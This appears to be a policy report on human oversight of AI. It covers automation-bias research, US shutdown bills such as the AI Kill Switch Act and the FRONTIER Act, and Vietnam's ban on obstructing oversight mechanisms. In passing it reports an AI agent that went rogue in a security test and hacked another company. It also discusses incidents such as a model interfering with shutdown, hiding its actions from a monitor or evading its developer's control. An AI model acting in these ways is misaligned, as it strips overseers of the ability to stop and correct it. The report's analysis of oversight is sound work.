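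People also reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and their rates of automation bias were only 3.9% and 9.0%. The experiment did not test whether people notice problems the system fails to flag, which an overseer can miss even if they never follow a wrong recommendation.

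The results differ so much partly because the tasks differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. Real oversight may also be harder than many experiments suggest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that organisations use AI systems only for tasks the systems do very well, so overseers must look for rare errors.

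### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the risks the AI Act addresses. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They did timed addition, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

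The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, with a weaker preference for Germans. The "fair" kind left out both characteristics. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI system, a third had a fair one and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with a generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

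The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. The fair system removed that preference, and the generic system reversed it, leading them to discriminate against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce nationality bias.

These professionals ignored many of the system's recommendations, but its bias still influenced their choices. Even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

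Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Their data only partly support this, because personal preferences influenced choices about as much with an AI system as without one. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

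Participants earned more when the applicants they chose had performed better, and earned nothing for being fair. The generic systems also predicted performance more accurately on the data used to build them. An official with a legal duty to prevent discrimination might behave differently, but many real overseers work for a bank or employer that rewards them similarly.

### Whether adding a person improves decisions

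*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

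People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27).

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI system did the task better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI system did, letting people make the final decision led to worse performance than the AI system alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the combination 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task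 are also worse at judging when to trust the AI system.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so there are probably more tasks now in which giving a human the final say lowers accuracy. People may also gain little from using a strong system. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

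This is a serious problem for laws that justify human review by its accuracy, but oversight has other purposes. It lets a caseworker hear an applicant's explanation or a supervisor shut down a system that has started to fail, and the pooled experiments mostly did not measure either.

The studies also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions that told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people received explanations of the AI system's output but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values included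 zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

Many overseers get no feedback of this kind at work. A loan officer, for example, never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Berger and colleagues therefore give more reason to think that oversight could improve than to think that organisations run it well now.

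### Lost skill

An overseer's ability may also decline because the AI system now does the work that kept her in practice. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight in this way. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may stop noticing when an important clause is missing.

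The evidence so far is mixed. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so differences in patients or working conditions may have contributed to the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used an AI system. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final figure did not differ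 significantly from the first. The share for experienced doctors stayed at 27% to 28% throughout.

The trial is better designed for this purpose, but most doctors performed only about 100 to 300 procedures with AI, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer afterwards. It is somewhat reassuring about short exposure but provides little evidence about doctors who have relied on AI for ten years.

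### Shifting blame to the overseer

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can fail and also cause harm. People are generally poor at judging when to depart from an algorithm's advice, yet requiring someone to review its decisions makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. A government agency can then adopt the algorithm and, when it harms someone, blame the official who approved the result. The agency and the company that built the algorithm escape much of the responsibility.

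The argument builds on the "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin discusses the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin sees the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that usually works. Even if the distraction was predictable, both the driver and the company could be at fault.

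Htin notes that people blame social workers for ignoring the data if they override a risk score and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing bias if they follow a score that turns out to discriminate. The EDPS adds that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Employees with formal authority to reverse a decision may therefore have good reason not to use it.

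In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. This is a fair complaint about vague assurances, but it is weaker against a law that specifies what the overseer must be able to do, provided that somebody checks compliance.

### What might make oversight work better

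Better interfaces are the most popular remedy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that non-experts using AI recommendations to make parole decisions decided more fairly when they saw explanations that addressed the recommendations' fairness. Other designs slow the overseer down, such as Htin's suggestion that judges write out their reasoning before they see a risk score. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference on average, so a provider should not assume that adding them will help.

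Training has limits too. Sánchez reports that physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice, though they may have done better than untrained physicians would have. Htin proposes that operators practise handling failures, much as pilots rehearse emergencies, and the World Economic Forum article recommends that they also work regularly without the AI system.

Limits on overseers' workload address a cause of poor oversight that warnings and training cannot remove. But employers have the least incentive to adopt this remedy, because they often bought the system to save staff time.

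A more ambitious reply is to stop depending on the individual overseer. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the Joint Research Centre study, recommends that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Gaudeul and colleagues would also have organisations review overrides, which can introduce discrimination as well as correct it. Green would go further and require a government agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

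Sánchez describes one example of such evidence, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI system's mistakes, but it showed that radiologists and AI together outperformed standard reading. Few employers or benefits offices could run a trial of that size, though many could compare outcomes on a smaller scale.

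### Automation bias as a legal problem

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty only to inform overseers, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. They favour a stricter reading that also requires providers to assess whether their measures work.

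The duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, although the deployer decides how many files each reviewer gets and what happens to reviewers who make mistakes. The Act's provision on deployers does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the deployer's duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers includes dealing with the causes of bias that the deployer controls.

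Proving a breach would be difficult. If a recruiter rejects a well-qualified applicant to whom the software gave a low score, she may have deferred to the score, or she may have read the application and reached the same view. It is rarely possible to tell which from one decision. Psychologists usually establish bias by comparing many decisions under experimental conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating an employer's process for such an experiment would usually cost too much. They think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias and whether timestamps suggest they were not paying attention.

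The court would also need some idea of what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised level. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. So an overseer who accepted the software's selection may have trusted it too much, or may have made a defensible judgement.

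Naming only automation bias could also lead providers to design systems that encourage distrust, for instance by displaying warnings that the output may be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overseers might then reject too many good recommendations, which would harm both the deployer and the people affected. Participants in the West Point and Joint Research Centre experiments already rejected a good deal of sound advice, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

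Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. A regulator could then check whether the company had addressed known causes such as excessive workload, which is much easier to establish than what a recruiter was thinking.

### Failed oversight is not proof of obstruction

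The same difficulty affects any law that forbids obstructing oversight. Suppose reviewers at three benefits offices agree with the software's recommendations 99% of the time. At the first, the software is very accurate, so reviewers find little to correct. At the second, each reviewer gets 400 files a day and cannot read them properly. At the third, a manager has set the system to discard any rejection a reviewer enters. Only that manager has plainly disabled an oversight mechanism, but the agreement rate is the same in all three offices.

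The overloaded office may well have broken a different rule, such as the AI Act's duty to support overseers. Whether it also obstructed oversight depends on how the ban treats carelessness and on what the office's managers knew. The case resembles ordinary bad management if the quota was an accident of budgeting, but looks much more like obstruction if they chose 400 files because nobody could review that many. An investigator would have to find emails showing that intent, or the changed settings, because the reviewers' error rate can't distinguish the two cases.

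A law that treated missed errors alone as proof of obstruction would also tend to implicate the wrong person. The reviewer's name is on the decision, but the people who set her quota or designed her interface may not appear in the file. The ban would then create another moral crumple zone, because she would be the easiest person to accuse.

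## What must AI companies be able to shut down, and who can order it?

If reviewers miss an AI system's errors, someone may still be able to limit the harm by turning the system off. Shutdown capability is the technical ability to stop a model or system from running, or to cut off access to it. American lawmakers have tried several times to make AI companies maintain this capability, so far with little success.

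California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant halting the model's training and the operation of the model and any derivatives the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

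Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing resources, but it also covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The bill as introduced would have required deployers to be able to disable such a system and return the facility to human control. The enacted version appears to require only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. If so, the act is not really a shutdown law, although people often describe it as one.

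The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed proposal so far. According to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026), Representatives Lieu and Moran announced it days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, a system must have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year to be covered, and affiliates' revenue counts towards that total. The bill covers only companies that offer the system through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and exempts those that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

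Read literally, the revenue test would exempt new models at first. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no shutdown duty for it until January 2028 at the earliest. The duty would therefore be missing in the months when people know least about how the model behaves. Regulators might avoid this by treating successive versions as a single "technology". The bill also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, to update the definitions every year.

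The bill also seems to exclude models used only inside a company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer in a test. Even so, the bill might not have applied to the breach, which preceded it, if the model was never offered to third parties.

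### Four actions and some milder ones

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs;
- terminate users' access to the system;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking an incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service;
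- shut the system down.

If a company terminates its customers' access, its own staff and agents can still run the model. Stopping inference would prevent that use too. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain what it adds to stopping inference. The term might include halting further training, which SB 1047 covered expressly. The Secretary's rule would need to settle this, because a company that can stop inference but can't interrupt a training run might believe it has complied.

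The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced that the bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. However, throttling is not one of the four required actions. It belongs to a separate list of graduated measures, which the Secretary must consider when writing the rule but need not adopt. They would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident, and would depend on how severe and immediate the risk is. Besides suspension and shutdown, they include:

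- slowing the model, limiting users' access or reducing its computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

Suppose a company's AI agents began using a payment tool in ways nobody intended. With graduated controls, the company could disable the tool and leave everything else running. If it could only shut down the whole system, managers would probably hesitate to do so for a fault that affected one customer in a thousand. Measures short of a full shutdown therefore seem important enough to be mandatory.

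The Secretary would have 90 days to issue the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to build their controls before they received the standards.

### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents range from interference with a shutdown instruction to unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. The ordered action must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, and may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out.

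A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (the record of its operation). Without them, investigators might never find out what went wrong, and the company could not restart the model if the order proved mistaken. The company must also notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report the order to Congress.

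The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order remains in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the provision on emergency orders. That provision also requires companies to preserve evidence and notify users, so a company could face the higher fine even if it shut the model down on time. In setting the amount, the Secretary must consider factors including the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily.

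These maximums do not rise with a company's size. A system that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed that. A system earning $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so its owner might lose less by paying $20 million than by obeying an order to stop. But the owner could not safely rely on paying the fine, because the Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

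Under the bill, a "de minimis violation", or a "technical defect" that results in a violation, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The sponsors presumably had minor faults in mind, but the wording does not clearly require a technical defect to be minor. A software bug is a technical defect in the ordinary sense, so the clause, read literally, could excuse a company whose stop control failed during an emergency because of a bug, provided the company fixed it within that period.

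The 30 days also run from discovery of the fault, and the bill does not expressly require companies to test their shutdown controls. A company that never tests its control may not discover the fault until it needs the control. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that a law can authorise an emergency shutdown without anyone knowing whether the procedure works. Congress could fix both problems by requiring regular tests and excluding emergency orders from the 30-day clause.

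### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text from July, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as the model helping to develop a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

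Commerce could therefore act before anything had gone wrong, while Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. For example, if testers found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Commerce could restrict the company's internal use of it. If a released model hid its actions from a monitor, Homeland Security could act immediately, even if the deception caused no damage. Commerce would first have to connect the deception to a risk of mass casualties or enormous losses.

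Commerce would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding.

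Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must rescind it once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed. An order can also be narrow. For example, Commerce could bar the general public from using a model while allowing vetted laboratories to continue, or permit use only with certain safeguards.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, so a company could not avoid the order by transferring the model to a subsidiary. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. A cloud company that knowingly helped the developer keep a suspended model running would probably be bound too.

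Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model, including those made by fine-tuning it, compressing its weights or merging them with another model's. It extends to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Otherwise a developer could use the suspended model to train a near-copy and release that instead. But covering these additional models does not make the order bind additional people. A foreign company that independently trained its own model on the suspended model's outputs would not be acting in concert with the developer, so the order would probably not bind it.

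The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a company could lose 45 days of business without any ordinary judicial review.

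The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges decide whether the Secretary acted reasonably and lawfully, and cannot simply substitute their own view of the risk.

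| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Yes | None in section 8 |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable |
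| Maximum civil penalty for breaching an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |
| Criminal penalty | None | For wilful violations, up to $1 million per violation, ten years in prison, or both |

The criminal penalty could deter executives more than the fines. An executive might decide that the company can afford $10 million a day but would be less willing to risk ten years in prison.

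To pass both bills, Congress would also need to reconcile them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 8 as the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text adds that no other law authorises such action unless it expressly refers to section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not do. Homeland Security could reply that its orders respond to incidents that have already happened. But if an order were based substantially on fear of an imminent catastrophe, the company could ask a court to declare it unenforceable.

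### Revisions and rival bills in November 2026

Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which strengthens his position but does not get the bill out of committee.

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office gives the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the kind of law it means.

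ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to set up. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which would preempt weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Lieu also opposes barring states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

The revision may have cost the bill its Republican support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on 4 December that Obernolte, who led the original bill, had not formally joined the new one, though Trahan was still talking to him. They list two other serious bills on frontier AI, both of which would also let the government block dangerous models:

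- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's power to stop models as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues note that the discussion draft that followed would give the Secretary of Commerce this power almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to begin. The draft would also let a federal agency require companies to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight, which is closer to a duty to staff oversight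 than anything in the other federal bills discussed here.

### Published weights

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights have been published or stolen. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and the developer and the Secretary may not know who has one.

The bills deal with this mostly by limiting what they require. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", which may not include publishing model weights for download. When updating the Act's definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make their weights available, so a later rule might extend the duty, though it couldn't give developers control over copies that other people already have.

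Regulators could act earlier, while the developer still has the only copy. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce restrict a model's deployment, which includes making it available for copying, if the risk is already imminent. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a change that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Neither provision helps if the danger becomes apparent only after the weights are released.

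Another option is to require computing companies to switch off dangerous copies, since many users rent the expensive hardware needed to run a very large model. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a covered model. This could remove the most powerful copies from commercial data centres, but it would miss smaller models, private hardware and servers abroad. A shutdown duty is therefore at best a partial remedy for published weights, and the decision to publish matters more.

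### Customers who depend on the model

Shutting down a model affects everyone who relies on it in their work. For example, a wholesaler that supplies 300 pharmacies might use the model to decide which medicines to send where. If the developer shuts it down at noon because of a fault in an unrelated use, that afternoon's deliveries may not go out.

The AI Kill Switch Act's provision for backup systems and earlier versions would help if the Secretary made it mandatory. But an earlier version might have the same fault or not work with a customer's software. The duty to notify users arises only after an order, so customers might learn about the shutdown as it happened. The wholesaler would do better to have its own fallback, such as a standing delivery list that staff can use for a day or two.

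Dependence on a model may also make officials reluctant to use the power. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on one model, the Secretary will need much stronger evidence before ordering a full stop. Section 8 allows narrower orders, which could reduce this reluctance because Commerce could restrict the dangerous use and exempt the hospitals. But the developer would need the technical ability to separate those uses, and section 8 does not require it to build that ability. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point because it would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use.

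### Wrongful or political orders

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes. Charles (2026) raised this objection in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warning that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim".

That overstates what the bill allows. The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress. But the objection has some merit because the definition of an incident is broad. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Current models do unintended things often enough that a hostile official could probably find an example. The Secretary also decides the company's first appeal, and can reject it by doing nothing.

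Section 8 offers better protection against a bad order, because it requires evidence of an extreme risk and its orders expire. Its weakness is that ordinary judicial review is unavailable for 45 days. One compromise would be a short initial order, with a hearing before a judge within days. Officials could still act quickly in an emergency, and a company would not have to wait weeks for an independent decision.

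Other critics worry that the government would do too little. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the FRONTIER Act would let officials see a lot but act only on large events. ARI complained that the July text lets a developer decide whether to release a dangerous model. ARI is right except when the danger is imminent, in which case Commerce could intervene.

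These criticisms conflict, since a lower threshold for orders would make orders easier to abuse. The graduated measures could partly resolve this. A low threshold is easier to accept if it permits only mild measures, such as disabling one tool for a week, and a full shutdown still requires strong evidence.

### Shutdowns that cause harm

Stopping an AI system can be dangerous. If a system balancing the load on a power grid suddenly stops, it may cause a blackout. An agent halted while moving a company's records to a new database might leave them split between the old database and the new one, with neither usable.

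SB 1047 would have required developers to take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting down a model. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires the Secretary to consider this risk when writing the rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than either by requiring that a high-risk system be able to halt in a safe state, which means someone must work out in advance what will happen when it stops.

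For an agent, a safe stop might mean refusing new tasks, finishing or reversing the current step, and then ending the process. This works well for a routine fault. But if the agent is attacking another company's network, finishing the current step may let the attack succeed. The operator therefore needs both an orderly stop and an immediate one, and someone with the authority to choose between them.

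The developer often can't make that choice well by itself. It may know that its model is running at a utility without knowing whether the model is drafting emails or controlling a substation. Only the utility knows whether its engineers can take over manually and how long they would need. A developer that bears the duty alone will therefore overlook some of the worst consequences of a shutdown. Montana's original proposal put the duty on the deployer, which makes more sense for infrastructure. But the deployer would still need the developer to stop a model that was misbehaving everywhere at once.

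## What does a law against obstructing oversight forbid?

A duty to build a stop control does not by itself forbid anyone from disconnecting it. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15) contains both a duty and a ban. LuatVietnam's *06 prohibited acts in artificial intelligence activities from March 1, 2026* lists the six groups of acts that Article 7 prohibits. Most involve misusing AI or its training data, for example to spread fake content that endangers national security. Article 7(4) instead protects the means of supervising AI. It prohibits, in VGP's translation, "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying human oversight, intervention, and control mechanisms" that the law provides for.

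The clause is a single sentence, and the law does not define its terms. What the clause forbids therefore depends heavily on its exact wording, which English versions do not always preserve.

### The Vietnamese text and its translations

VGP marks its translation "for reference only". The authoritative text is *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) by Quốc hội, the National Assembly. It uses three verbs for the forbidden conduct: *cản trở* (hinder or obstruct), *vô hiệu hóa* (disable or make ineffective) and *làm sai lệch* (distort or falsify). It protects mechanisms for *giám sát* (supervision or monitoring), *can thiệp* (intervention) and *kiểm soát* (control).

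VGP uses "oversight" for both *giám sát* in Article 7(4)'s ban and *kiểm soát* in the principles in Article 4, but translates *giám sát* as "monitor" in the deployer's duties. Someone reading only VGP's version would see a match between Articles 4 and 7 that the Vietnamese lacks, and miss one between the ban and the deployer's duties. A second English version, the legal database LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly, 2025), translates *giám sát* as "supervision" and *kiểm soát* as "control".

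The translations also differ on whom the law covers and what users may change. The Vietnamese text of Article 2 applies the law to Vietnamese "agencies" as well as organisations and individuals. LuatVietnam's version keeps "agencies" but VGP's omits it, so a reader of VGP's version might wonder whether the law covers a ministry. Article 14(3) requires users of high-risk systems not to alter a system's features *trái phép*, which VGP translates as "unauthorized" and LuatVietnam as "illegally". The phrase ordinarily means "without permission", so "unauthorized" seems the better translation.

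### Obstructing, disabling and falsifying

Disabling is the easiest of the three to recognise. If a technician removes a nurse's permission to change the priority a triage system gives a patient, he has disabled her override, even if the button is still on her screen. The Vietnamese verb also covers making something ineffective, so it would apply to rerouting a stop command to an unused address.

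Someone can obstruct an oversight mechanism while leaving it in working order. For example, a plant manager might require three signatures before an operator may pause a system. But every approval step hinders intervention a little, and some prevent mistakes. The law sets no threshold at which a hindrance becomes a violation.

The verb translated as "falsifying", *làm sai lệch*, is broader than the English word, which usually applies to documents rather than mechanisms. It can mean making something deviate from what is correct. An employee who raises an alarm's threshold until it never sounds has distorted the alarm without forging anything. Article 7(5) uses the same verb for tampering with mandatory information, labels and warnings, so the two clauses overlap on records.

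All three acts are prohibited even if they cause no harm. By contrast, Article 7(2) prohibits the deceptive use of simulated people or events only where it seriously harms people's rights or interests.

### Which mechanisms the ban protects

The ban ends with the words *theo quy định của Luật này*, "as prescribed in this Law". This phrase most naturally describes the mechanisms, so the ban protects only mechanisms that the law provides for. Deciding which mechanisms those are is difficult.

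On a narrow reading, the ban on obstructing oversight protects only the mechanisms for high-risk systems in Article 14, which providers must design and deployers must preserve. Article 15, on medium- and low-risk systems, requires transparency and explanations to the authorities but no means of human intervention. The ban would then not cover disabling the pause button on an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

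The list of high-risk systems would largely determine the ban's reach. Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed Decision No. 33/2026/QĐ-TTg, which established the list, according to *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The list has 46 systems, according to VietNam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026).

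A wider reading relies on Article 4(2), which calls for human control over every decision and action of an AI system, and the ability to intervene in them, whatever the system's risk level. The wording of Article 7(4) gives this reading some support. It protects mechanisms for supervision, intervention and control, but Article 14 mentions only supervision and intervention when it describes what people must be able to do. For "control" in Article 7(4) to add anything, it probably has to refer back to Article 4.

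But Article 4 states a principle without prescribing a mechanism. A company could not tell from it whether its chatbot needs a pause button, let alone whether removing one would be a violation. A rule that exposes people to penalties should be more definite, so the narrow reading seems safer. Article 27(3) requires public agencies to prepare an impact assessment for any system that significantly affects human rights, social fairness or the public interest, even if it is not high-risk. The assessment must cover how people will be able to supervise the system and intervene. There is a good case for also protecting the mechanisms an agency adopts for this purpose.

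Even for a high-risk system, the law may not protect every control. Suppose a provider installs a main stop switch and a spare in another room. If the main switch meets the design duty by itself, removing the spare might not breach the ban. The answer would be different if the provider had relied on both switches to show that the system met Article 14.

### How the wording changed in 2025

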